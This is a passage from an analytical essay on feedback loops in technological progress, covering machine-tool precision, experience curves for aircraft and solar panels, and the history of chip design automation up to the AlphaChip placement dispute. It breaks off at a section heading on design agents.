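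Swyt puts the general trend in all three classes at a threefold tightening of tolerances every ten years, which means accuracy improves by about 12% a year and doubles every 6.3 years. He also cites an industry assessment that gives 5 micrometres as the limit of normal production in 1980, and a machine from about 1990 designed to hold 1.5 micrometres. The improvement between these two figures is a little over threefold, which matches the trend, although Swyt calls it fivefold.

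Productivity improved along with accuracy. *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (Bohn, 2005) draws on Ramchandran Jaikumar's study of the Italian gunmaker Beretta, which changed its manufacturing system six times between 1810 and 1987. The changes multiplied productivity by 4, 3, 3, 1.5, 3 and 3, or by about 490 in all. These gains came from new ways of organizing work as well as from better machines.

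| Measure | Period | Improvement | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance in normal machining (Swyt; later values projected) | 1970–2000 | 20 to 1 micrometres | 6.9 years |
| Accuracy of the most precise work (Shore) | about 50 years | 1,000 times | 5 years |
| Average motor power of a machine tool (Carlsson) | 1938–1958 | 11.9 to 50 horsepower | 9.7 years |
| Productivity at Beretta (Bohn) | 1810–1987 | about 490 times | 20 years |
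| Transistors on a leading chip (Moore's law) | | | 2 years |

The table slightly exaggerates how much more slowly machine tools improved than chips. Machining accuracy is measured as a length, but transistors fill an area, so halving every length in a chip's pattern makes room for four times as many. If chip makers relied on shrinking alone, they could keep up with Moore's law by halving these lengths every four years. Machining accuracy took five to seven years to double.

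The growth also seems to have slowed. Swyt expected precision machining to improve from 75 to 10 nanometres between 1980 and 2000, a doubling of precision about every seven years. Taniguchi's chart, as Zhang and colleagues read it, gives 5 nanometres for 2020, which would be only one doubling in twenty years. For normal machining, the chart gives 200 nanometres for 2020, five times finer than Swyt's figure for 2000, which implies a doubling time of nearly nine years. These are projections, but Zhang and colleagues found the 2020 values very close to the state of the art in 2019, especially for ultraprecision work. The chart's 2020 value for ultraprecision work is 0.3 nanometres, and an atom is 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres across. Engineers can quote smaller errors only as averages over many atoms.

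Figures from before the twentieth century are hard to compare with these. Works in Progress quotes Simon Winchester as saying that Hall needed to machine his rifle parts to a fiftieth of a millimetre, or 20 micrometres, which is also Swyt's limit for normal machining in the 1970s. But Hall was making small parts with elaborate checks, while Swyt's figure covers the machines that make cars and aircraft, and much of the progress in the intervening 150 years went into speed, size and cost.

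### From firearms to sewing machines and bicycles

The people who improved machine tools were often trying to make something else. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) traces how methods spread from one American industry to the next. Until about 1840, few firms specialized in machinery. Machinery was expensive to transport, so each workshop made many kinds for nearby customers, and a textile machinery shop might also build locomotives. As railways made freight cheaper, more firms could specialize.

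Gun makers needed large numbers of nearly identical metal parts, and their factories did much to develop the milling machine and the turret lathe, which carries several cutters on a revolving head. By 1880, milling machines made up 25 to 30% of the machines in some arms factories. Sewing machine makers had to cut and shape metal in the same ways. Rosenberg calls this technological convergence. Industries with unrelated products and customers share the same production problems, so a machine that solves a problem in one is useful in the others.

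Some of the methods spread as workers moved between firms. Albert Eames, who had worked in firearms, introduced a press for making casting moulds at a sewing-machine company around 1873. Brown & Sharpe, a Rhode Island firm, made both sewing machines and machine tools. It used its own inventions to make both and sold those inventions to other manufacturers. It also trained workers who went on to found their own firms.

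The bicycle came next. In 1878 Albert Pope produced his first bicycles in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Connecticut. Bicycles created demand for ball bearings, whose hardened steel balls had to be ground to make them almost perfectly round and equal in size. Some bicycle makers later switched to cars, and after 1900 the car industry bought 25 to 30% of machine-tool output.

Improvements also flowed back into the tools. The machines for making Colt's revolver had working parts arranged around a centre, as in the revolver. Later, car makers gave tool designers many successful mechanisms to reuse. *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies Rosenberg's analysis to computing and emphasizes this collective learning, in which competing suppliers build a common pool of knowledge.

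Rosenberg's history makes the loop look stronger than a study of any one machine would, because a grinding machine developed for sewing-machine parts could end up finishing parts for lathes. It also shows how much the loop depended on outside demand and money, since each round began with customers who wanted a new product in large numbers and paid for the machines. For firearms, the historian Merritt Roe Smith estimated that the federal government invested more than two million dollars in uniform standards over forty years, and he thought nobody else could have financed it.

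### Why a real loop gave slow growth

There are good reasons to think that the feedback strength of machine tools was well below one, though nobody seems to have measured it. Slow growth does not prove that a loop is weak, because the pace also depends on outside inputs.

A more accurate machine removes only some of the causes of error in the next one. Suppose that ten independent causes contribute equally to a lathe's error, and better parts eliminate one of them. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total error falls to √(9/10) of its original value, a reduction of only about 5%. Better parts also do little about errors caused by heat. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, according to Control Engineering's *Ultra-precision nanotechnology*, so a one-metre bar that warms by a tenth of a degree grows by 1.2 micrometres.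 That is more than the total tolerance that Swyt projected for normal machining in 2000.

Cutting materials and the machines that used them also limited each other. At the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company, the cutters gave out long before the machines reached full power. Later, cemented carbide, a much harder cutting material from the years between the world wars, allowed speeds that required more rigid and powerful machines, which helps explain the rise in motor power after 1938.

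Skilled labour was harder still to speed up, because a better lathe could save a mechanic some work but did little to shorten an apprenticeship. According to *Finishing Of Surface Plates Continued*, an old workshop text on Chest of Books, any surface plate made on a planing machine still needed adjustment by hand. Hall employed boys to run his machines, but he needed an equal number of mechanics to work on them. Bohn describes how early gunmakers learned by watching a master, because much of the critical knowledge existed only as skill.

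Factories took a long time to adopt better machines. The American system of interchangeable parts dates from about 1830 and reached Beretta in 1860. Numerical control, in which coded instructions guide the cutter, dates from about 1960 in Jaikumar's chronology and reached Beretta in 1976. Beretta then needed about ten years to absorb each new system. American factories bought huge numbers of machine tools during the Second World War, and Carlsson found that these wartime plants still played a major role in 1983. If machines last 25 years and a factory replaces an equal number each year, only a fifth of them are new after five years, so old machines still make most of the parts for the next generation.

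The largest change in machine tools in the twentieth century came from another technology, the computer. In the late 1940s the engineer John Parsons wanted to mill aircraft wings from solid slabs of aluminium. Cutting too deep would weaken the wing, and cutting too little would leave it too heavy. He had already used a crude computer to calculate the shapes of helicopter blades and fed the results to a boring machine. The US Air Force paid for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop the idea, and the first commercial applications appeared in 1952. According to a NIST report, turning, milling and grinding had mostly improved gradually before computers controlled the machines, and then speed, automation and precision increased faster.

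## Aircraft and solar panels: exponential progress from growing production

Solar panels play almost no part in the design of better solar panels, yet their price has fallen exponentially. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that it fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, halving about every seven years. Makers of machine tools do use their own products, and the accuracy of machining doubled every five to seven years. So a technology can improve exponentially for decades without being used to improve itself, and about as fast as one that is. The best-known explanation is that manufacturers improve with practice, and they have made more every year.

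### Wright's aircraft

In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright, the director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of an aeroplane against the number already built. Costs fell steeply at first and then more gently. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line, which meant that each doubling of the total number built cut the labour per plane by the same percentage, about 20%. This pattern is called the experience curve, or Wright's law.

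Suppose the first plane takes 100,000 hours of work. The second then takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the 1,024th about 10,700. The first thousand planes remove almost nine tenths of the labour, but the next thousand remove only a fifth of what is left. If Z is the total number built so far and c₁ the cost of the first unit, the cost of the latest unit is

c = c₁ Z^(−b)

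where b sets how much each doubling saves. For a saving of 20%, b is 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.80.

Wright gave several explanations, which Mishina quotes in *Learning by New Experiences*. Workers became more proficient, and fewer design changes interrupted them. The factory could spread the time it spent setting up machines over more planes, and better tooling let it employ less skilled people. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, although many later writers did. None of these savings came from using the finished aircraft. Wright also studied only how a fixed design became cheaper to manufacture, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, so his curve doesn't measure how fast aircraft improved.

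Mishina studied the B-17, an American heavy bomber of the Second World War. The five planes that Boeing's Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316 hours, and Mishina's simplest fit gives a fall of 27.9% with each doubling of the total number built. But when Boeing cut production from a peak of 362 planes a month to 100, labour rose to 21,357 hours per plane. An experience curve would have predicted a further fall, because the total number built was still growing. Some of the earlier saving must therefore have come from the high rate of production, an effect economists call economies of scale, rather than from accumulated experience.

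### How growing production turns experience into an exponential

An experience curve relates cost to total production rather than to time. If a factory builds 100 planes every year, its total reaches 100 after one year, 200 after two, 400 after four and 800 after eight. Each doubling cuts costs by 20% but takes twice as long as the one before, so progress is much slower than exponential. But if the total doubles every three years, costs fall by 20% every three years for as long as the growth lasts.

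The political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, as Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* recounts. Let the total grow exponentially at a rate g from a starting value Z₀, so that Z = Z₀ e^(gt), and let c₀ be the cost at the start. Putting this into the experience curve gives

c = c₀ e^(−bgt)

and cost falls exponentially at the rate b × g. Someone who plots cost against the calendar sees a curve of the Moore's law kind, while someone who plots the same costs against total production sees an experience curve.

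The result fits the growth equation for self-improving technologies, dA/dt = k A^f. If A is the amount of the product that a dollar buys and Q is yearly production, the speed of improvement is proportional to Q × A^(1 − 1/b). Production therefore takes the place of the outside inputs k, and the feedback strength f is 1 − 1/b. For Wright's 20%, f is about −2.1. A negative value means that each gain makes the next one slower to arrive if production stays the same. When production grows at a rate n, the earlier formula n / (1 − f) gives steady growth of b × n, which matches Sahal's result, and this exponential growth comes entirely from the growth in production.

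### Solar panels

ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap published by the German engineering association VDMA, reports that solar panel prices fell by 26% with each doubling of total shipments between 1976 and 2025. This makes b about 0.43. Manufacturers had shipped panels with a total capacity of 3.1 gigawatts by the end of 2003 and 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025. That is ten doublings in 22 years, or one every 2.2 years, nearly the pace of Moore's law. By Sahal's formula, the price should have fallen by about 13% a year, halving every five years. Actual prices fell less steadily, departing widely from the trend between 2003 and 2012 and dropping steeply in 2023 and 2024.

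Shipments barely grew in 2025, to 706 gigawatts from 703 the year before, according to ITRPV. Cumulative shipments still rose by 29%, a little over a third of a doubling, so the curve implied a price about 10% lower. Instead the price rose by about a cent, to 9 cents per watt, after the Chinese government intervened in the market. One year is weak evidence against the curve, because prices reflect profits and losses as well as production costs.

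A longer pause in production growth would matter more. If shipments stayed at 706 gigawatts a year, the next doubling of the total would take 4.5 years and the one after that nine. With the same 26% saving per doubling, the price would fall by an average of 6.5% a year during the first doubling and 3.3% a year during the second. The price would no longer fall exponentially, even though manufacturers would still learn as much from each doubling as before.

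It is uncertain whether such a pause has begun. Enerdata's *The new Global Reality for PV Module Manufacturers* (2026) reports that shipments fell by 6% in 2025, while IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026) reports that installations grew by 16%. GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* reports a forecast that installations will fall in 2026, their first drop in over two decades, and recover to 864 gigawatts by 2030.

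### Testing Wright's law against Moore's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted six formulas to the data up to a given past year, then checked the forecasts against later costs. Wright's law forecast best. Moore's law, in the general form that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as accurate. A formula that used only yearly production, and so allowed for scale but not experience, did worse over short periods.

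The two laws tied because total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues divided each technology's rate of cost decline by the growth rate of its total production, which should equal b if Sahal was right. The results were close to the values of b they had measured directly. This is good evidence that both curves were close to exponential, but little evidence of what caused the savings, since the division would give b for any two exponentials. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* reports that Sahal's relation also holds when patents or revenue replace production.

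The costs of beer and offshore gas pipelines fell roughly exponentially, though more slowly than those of computers, even though neither product helps anyone make the next one. These data, from Nagy and colleagues, suggest that exponential improvement is more common than Bill Gates believed. They quote him as saying that it is rare and that computers have confused people about it.

Farmer and Lafond left production out and asked how far a simple time trend can be trusted. In their model the cost changes each year by an average percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The model predicts that the average squared error will grow in proportion to

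τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from errors in the estimated trend. With m at 5, the sum is 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for twenty, so the typical error is about nine times larger at twenty years. The real errors grew in much this way, though they were larger throughout, because a good year tended to follow a good year and a bad year a bad one.

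Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels started from 82 cents per watt in 2013 and gave a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030. For 2025, their formula gives a middle estimate of about 25 cents, with a 95% range from roughly 5 cents to $1.20. The 9 cents that ITRPV reports is inside this range and well below the middle estimate. Such a wide range allows for large changes of pace, so "exponential" is a fairly loose description of most of these curves. Farmer and Lafond had also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the data did not clearly show costs falling. The price of coal, for example, has had no long-term trend in 150 years, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose.

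### What the war revealed

When production grows steadily over time, statistics can't separate its effect on prices from the effect of time. Falling prices may also increase production, since customers buy more. Production in the Second World War avoided both problems because armies ordered what they needed with little regard to price, and their orders rose and fell with the fighting.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used three sets of American wartime records: monthly labour hours for 152 production series of aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late costs for 523 military products; and ten indices of contract prices. For each set, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with the passage of time, regardless of how much the factory had made. The time trend, which stands for outside progress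 such as knowledge from other industries, accounted for 33% of the fall in labour hours, 60% of the fall in product costs and 54% of the fall in contract prices.

Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. Ford's M-20 armoured car illustrates the role of experience. Production peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour per car kept falling, unlike the labour per B-17. The even split is only approximate, because labour hours can also fall when a factory buys more machines, and the researchers had no figures for research spending on each product. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when they allowed each branch of the War Department its own trend over time.

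If the split is roughly right for other products, the usual experience curve overstates how much a manufacturer gains by producing more. Costs would then also keep falling for a while if production stopped growing, as long as other industries kept supplying better materials and methods.

### The loop through the customers

Solar panels do belong to a feedback loop. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, who pay for more production, which gives manufacturers more experience and lowers the price again. The economist William Nordhaus wrote this down in a model that Lafond and colleagues use. Suppose that a 1% price cut raises sales by ε percent, and that demand also grows at a rate d for outside reasons, such as rising incomes or new subsidies. If experience is the only source of savings, the price falls at the rate

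b d / (1 − b ε).

When b is 0.43 and customers don't respond to price, the price falls at a rate of 0.43 × d. If they do respond, with ε at 1, it falls at 0.77 × d, about 1.8 times as fast.

In the growth equation, the response of sales to price adds ε to the feedback strength f, provided that we hold outside demand fixed rather than production itself. For solar panels, f becomes −1.3 + ε. If a 1% price cut raised sales by more than 2.3%, f would exceed one and progress would accelerate without any outside growth in demand. The threshold is about 4.6% if experience causes only half of the savings, as the wartime records suggest. Either way, the response has to weaken once most people who want panels have them.

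This loop differs from self-improvement because it works through money. If panel makers received a shipload of sealed panels from ten years in the future, they could sell them, but their engineers would be no better equipped to design the next model. Any product whose customers care about price, such as beer, has this kind of loop. Governments can also start it by subsidising early sales, which is one reason economists wanted to know whether experience really lowers costs.

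When a solar panel factory runs on solar power, panels help to make more panels. This is copying, as with the breeder reactor, rather than self-improvement. If a panel produces enough electricity in two years to make another panel, a group of panels that powered only panel factories could double in number about every two years, given enough silicon, workers and land.

Cheaper panels could also lower the factory's electricity bill. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that electricity is 10% of the cost of a panel and that making panels 1% cheaper makes electricity 0.5% cheaper. A 1% saving would then lead to only about 0.05% in further savings in total, so this loop would hardly change the curve.

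### Why some technologies improve faster than others

The table gives some of the average rates that Farmer and Lafond measured, over periods of 13 to 79 years.

| Technology | Change in unit cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Polyester fibre | −11% | 6 years |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
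| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% | 17 years |
| Beer (Japan) | −3% | 23 years |
| Milk (United States) | −2% | 35 years |

DNA sequencing improved fastest, although engineers make little use of DNA sequences when they design sequencing machines. They do use computers, so better chips may account for some of the rapid improvement.

By Sahal's formula, these rates can differ because of b, the saving per doubling, or g, the growth of total production. Total production of a new product can double in a year or two, but for an old one, such as milk, doubling may take decades. If total production grows by 3% a year and each doubling saves 20%, costs fall by only 1% a year.

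Another explanation is how narrowly engineers focus their improvements. Vepstas (2003), in *Why is Moore's Law Exponential?*, argues that chip makers aim nearly all their small improvements at one goal, while car makers spread theirs over many, such as comfort, fuel use and safety. Small improvements multiply when they serve the same goal. Ten gains of 3% make a product 34% better if they all improve one measure, but only 3% better on each measure if they are spread over ten. With ten such gains a year for twenty years, the first product becomes about 370 times as good on its single measure, and the second only 1.8 times as good on each of its ten.

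Cars support this idea, because their makers have sometimes concentrated on one goal. Henry Ford kept the Model T's design largely fixed and worked to make it cheaper, and its cost followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). But Vepstas's argument explains fast growth better than steady growth. He describes the individual improvements as roughly linear, and the product of a fixed number of linear trends isn't exponential. If ten factors each rise by 3% of their original value every year, the growth rate of their product starts at 30% and falls to about 19% after twenty years.

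A third possibility is that some designs are harder to change. McNerney and colleagues (2011), cited by Lafond and colleagues, modelled engineers who improve a product by trial and error. A change to one part often forces changes to others, and the more parts have to change together, the less likely the new combination is to be cheaper.

In a simplified version, each redesign gives every part it touches a random new cost between zero and one dollar, and engineers keep the redesign only if the total cost of those parts falls. If the parts now cost 10 cents each, a redesign succeeds one time in ten for a standalone part, one time in 50 for two linked parts, and about one time in 220 for three. Success also becomes rarer as costs fall. If the number of attempts grows in step with production, the result is an experience curve with b equal to 1/d, where d is the number of linked parts. Each doubling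 then cuts costs by 50% when d is 1, 29% when d is 2, and 21% when d is 3.

Wright's 20% would correspond to about three linked parts, and the 26% for solar panels to about two. An aeroplane has many thousands of parts, so these numbers can only be the size of a typical group of parts that engineers have to redesign together. If the model is right, a company could improve its product faster by dividing it into parts that engineers can change separately, even if it produced no more than before.

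## How computers came to design computers

Solar panels became cheaper as production grew, but they didn't help anyone design solar panels. Chip makers also learned from growing production, and their own engineers could use the chips as a tool. Since about 1970, engineers have handed one step of chip design after another to computers. They call the software that carries out or checks these steps design automation, and nobody could design a modern chip without it. This is certainly a loop, but a tool can be indispensable even if a slightly better version would hardly speed up the work.

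### From knives to simulators

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes how engineers in the 1960s and 1970s sketched chip layouts on graph paper. Technicians then copied each layer onto Rubylith, a red film on a clear plastic sheet, by cutting away parts of the film with a knife. A camera shrank the finished sheets up to 100 times to make the masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip. One slip of the blade could ruin weeks of work. Intel still used this method for its 8080 processor, which had a few thousand transistors. AMD's MI455X, a recent AI chip, has 320 billion. At 100 transistors a day, a technician would need about 13 million years of work to cut them all.

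In 1971 the company Calma supplied Intel with a system for drawing and editing layouts on a small computer. The computer took over storing and redrawing the pattern, while people still decided where everything went. Most designers still send finished layouts to the factory in a file format that Calma released in 1978.

Engineers used to test a new circuit by wiring it up from separate parts on a board. This worked badly for chips, because transistors and wires packed together on silicon behave differently from parts on a bench, and engineers can't replace a transistor inside a finished chip. SPICE, a program that Laurence Nagel and Donald Pederson of the University of California, Berkeley, presented in 1973, calculates how a circuit will behave before anyone makes it. It divides time into tiny steps and, at each step, searches for the voltages at which the current flowing into every junction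 equals the current flowing out. Correcting an error in simulation takes some computer time and can avoid the need for a new set of masks, which for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars and delays production by months.

SPICE is too slow to simulate billions of transistors together, so engineers use it on small standard circuits, called cells, and record each cell's delay in a table. Other programs then add up the delays along each path through the chip. Engineers can also simulate transistors that don't exist yet. According to Wong and colleagues, the first design kits for a new manufacturing process come entirely from simulation, and a factory's closest customers start planning with them up to two years before volume production.

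Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto made chip design easier to learn. Every factory had its own long list of rules for the width and spacing of wires. In their 1980 textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, Mead and Conway replaced these with a short set of rules in multiples of a single length, λ. A minimum wire width of 2λ meant 6 micrometres in a factory where λ was 3 micrometres, and 3 micrometres once the factory had halved λ. Designers could therefore shrink an existing layout. The rules were also simple geometry, so a program could check them. In 1979, students at about a dozen universities sent designs over a computer network to Conway's group, which had them manufactured and returned the chips about a month later. Today's rule manuals contain thousands of constraints, too many to check by eye on a layout with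 billions of shapes.

### Letting the computer choose the gates

Until the 1980s, designers chose each logic gate themselves. A gate is a small circuit that combines signals, for example by outputting a 1 only if both inputs are 1. In 1987 the company Synopsys released Design Compiler, the first commercial program for logic synthesis. The designer writes code that describes how data should move and change at each tick of the chip's clock, and the program chooses the gates and connects them. It tries thousands of alternatives to balance speed, area and power. A second program then proves mathematically that the gates do what the code describes. Without synthesis, a team would have to pick and connect billions of gates by hand.

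The gates also need positions and wires. Placement software assigns millions of cells to places on the chip, and routing software connects them through 10 to 19 layers of metal. Distance matters because a signal on a 5-gigahertz chip has only 0.2 billionths of a second to get from one storage element to the next. Even twenty cells can fill twenty places in about 2.4 billion billion ways, so no computer can try every arrangement of the cells on a real chip. The programs instead look for a good layout, and nobody knows how far it is from the best one.

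Verification, the search for mistakes before manufacture, takes up to 70% of the effort on some projects. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take more than 580 years. Engineers instead run millions of random tests and use programs that can prove certain properties hold for every input. They also load the design onto large arrays of reprogrammable chips, which imitate it about 1,000 times faster than software can. Such an array runs at about 50 megahertz, so imitating one second of a 5-gigahertz chip's operation takes 100 seconds, compared with more than a day in ordinary software.

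Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026) reports that engineers at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, use billions of hours of computing a year to test their chip designs. One billion hours would keep about 114,000 processors running nonstop for a year.

Computers also correct the masks. For many years, factories have printed details much smaller than the wavelength of their light, which is 193 nanometres in the most common advanced machines. This blurs the image, which rounds corners and shortens lines. Software predicts the blur and distorts the pattern on the mask to compensate, so the printed shape is close to the intended one. The corrected mask no longer looks like the circuit, and nobody could draw it by hand.

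### Engelbart's plan

Engineers built this loop piece by piece, as each new chip outgrew the old methods. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had proposed building a similar loop on purpose. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he planned to use computers to help people solve complex problems, starting with computer programmers. He chose them partly because his own research depended on programming, so better tools would help his group build the next ones sooner. He later called this strategy bootstrapping.

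His group used its own system for its daily work and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing. But the group's progress didn't accelerate sharply. Several members left for Xerox in the early 1970s, and the institute sold the system later in the decade. The plan was structured like a self-improving technology, but it still depended on outside inputs, and nobody measured how much each tool sped up the development of the next.

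### What the tools were worth

ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), a planning document by committees from across the chip industry, estimated that designing a chip for a handheld computer cost about $15 million, and would have cost $342 million if design methods had not improved since 1993. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011) put the corresponding figures for a larger chip at $25.7 million and about $7,708 million.

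Nobody observed the higher figures. ITRS calculated both costs in each pair with the same formula:

design cost = (gates in the chip ÷ gates per designer per year) × yearly cost of a designer

The research firm Gartner/Dataquest put a designer's output at 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001. In 1990 a designer cost $181,568 a year in salary and overheads, which rose by 5% a year, and $99,301 in software, which rose by 3.9%. By 2001 the total was about $462,000 a year. The 2001 chip had 3 million gates, so it needed 33 years of one designer's work at the 2001 output and would have needed 750 years at the 1990 output. At the 2001 cost per designer, that comes to $15.2 million and $346 million, close to the published figures. The "without" cost is therefore what the 2001 chip would have cost at 1990 productivity.

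The ratio between the two costs is therefore the ratio between the two productivities. For 2001 it is 91,000 to 4,000, or 23. For 2011 it is 1,200,000 to 4,000, or 300. The "without" cost depends mostly on the size of the chip that ITRS chose as its example. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009) had put that cost at about $1,800 million, less than a quarter of the figure two years later.

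Much of the 300-fold gain did not come from better software, so it is weaker evidence for the loop than it appears. The 2011 edition lists nine steps.

| Year | Change | Output per designer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Design teams do their own automatic placement and routing | 1.4 |
| 1995 | Engineers who can carry out every step for a block | 1.6 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 4.4 |
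| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 1.4 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from synthesis to layout | 1.6 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 1.4 |
| 2005 | Modelling at a more abstract level | 1.6 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 3 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores on one chip | 2 |

Together, the three kinds of block reuse and the identical cores raised output about 37-fold by letting designers copy existing circuits. The 1995 change was in how companies divided up the work. The four remaining steps, mainly about tools, raised output only 5-fold. The split isn't clean, since designers need software to fit copied blocks together and check them, but copying clearly contributed more. Wong and colleagues report that only 20 to 30% of the design code in most modern chips of this kind is new work by the company's own engineers.

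Designers in 1990 already had SPICE, synthesis and layout software, so the estimate also leaves out everything that automation had contributed before then. On the other hand, no company would have paid for more than 12,000 years of designers' work on one chip for a portable device. As ITRS acknowledges, companies would have designed simpler chips instead.

The data are also sparse. After a design automation conference in June 2011, a market analyst at Semico wrote in Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) that several people, whom he did not name, had complained to him that the roadmap's well-known cost slide used figures from one company and showed the cost of a single design. He considered the data accurate for what they covered but objected to applying them to the whole industry. He also explained that better data are scarce because companies keep design costs secret, since a competitor could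 use them to work out how low their prices can go. The productivity figures are uncertain too. ITRS cites a Japanese estimate for 1999 that is 6 to 12 times higher than Gartner/Dataquest's.

### The design productivity gap

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors praised the design tools but warned that they were falling behind. The number of transistors a factory could put on a chip was growing faster than designers' ability to use them. The industry calls this the design productivity gap.

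By the figures in the 2011 edition, output per designer grew by 31% a year from 1990 to 2011. At the pace of Moore's law, transistor counts grew by 41% a year. To use every new transistor on a leading chip and finish each design in the same time, a company would have had to enlarge its design team by about 8% a year, or nearly fivefold over the period. Wong and colleagues describe a wider gap in 2026, with chip complexity growing by roughly 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the team would have to grow by 25% a year.

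The gap also gives a rough idea of the loop's strength. Suppose that design alone limits progress, that the team stays the same size, and that each new chip has twice as many transistors as the last. The time to design a chip is then its transistor count divided by the team's yearly output. If output grows as fast as transistor counts, every doubling takes equally long, and the feedback strength f is one. If output grows more slowly, f is its continuous growth rate divided by that of transistor counts.

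For growth rates of 31% and 41% a year, f is 0.78, and each doubling would take 1.16 times as long as the one before. For 20% and 50%, f is 0.45, and each would take about 1.5 times as long. Even these values of f are probably too high, because they include all of the growth in designers' output, not just the part due to better chips. If only the fivefold gain from tools is counted, f falls to about 0.2, and part of that gain came from programmers devising better methods, not from faster computers.

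So with a fixed team, the design loop alone would have produced slower-than-exponential growth. Companies made up the difference by adding engineers, part of a wider rise in research effort across the industry, and by filling spare chip area with copies, such as memory and identical cores, which need little new design. They still left some of the area unfilled. Kahng and Koushanfar, in *Evolving EDA Beyond its E-Roots*, cite an estimate that each new manufacturing process offered twice as many transistors in the same area, while leading products achieved only 1.6 times as many. After five such steps, the products would have about a third of the density that the factories offered.

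### AI places the blocks

The newest tools use machine learning. In June 2021, Google researchers published a method in *Nature* for placing macros, the large blocks of a chip such as memories. The program, later named AlphaChip, puts the blocks on a grid one at a time. It then receives a score based on the length of the wires and how crowded the layout is, and over many attempts it learns to produce layouts that score better. The researchers claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

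Google has used AlphaChip layouts in its TPUs, the chips on which it trains and runs its AI systems. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to critics, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) count 10 of these layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, and say that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew each time. All three worked on AlphaChip, and outsiders can't check these claims because the chip designs are secret.

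Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the method on public circuits and disputed its advantage. Goldie and colleagues replied that this first test was unfair because the critics had not trained the program on other chips beforehand, had given it a twentieth of the processes that collect experience, and had stopped some of the training early. Goldie and colleagues also reported a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Licence terms prevented them from publishing the details. By their account, *Nature* investigated their paper and upheld it in 2024.

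In a later revision of their study, Cheng and colleagues started from the trained model that Google had released, used about ten times as many processes to collect training data as before, and doubled the recommended length of training. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Annealing gave shorter wires in seven of nine cases, while AlphaChip gave better timing in six of nine. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large circuits. On one of these circuits, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as annealing, and a commercial program produced shorter wires than both with a tiny fraction of the computing that either used.

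Both sides have a stake in the result, since Kahng had worked on one of the older methods that Google claimed AlphaChip beat. But Cheng and colleagues published their circuits and scripts, and they report that Google's data and code were still not fully available in November 2025. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit to manufacture, but there is no comparable public evidence that it beats older software. *Nature*'s inquiry could not settle whether it does, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats the quality of expert layouts as a goal to reach.

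The dispute matters less to the strength of the loop than it seems. Annealing and the commercial programs also run on computers, so AlphaChip strengthens the loop only by as much as it outperforms them. The human experts in the study also needed less than 12 hours for each design.

### AlphaEvolve and the design agents

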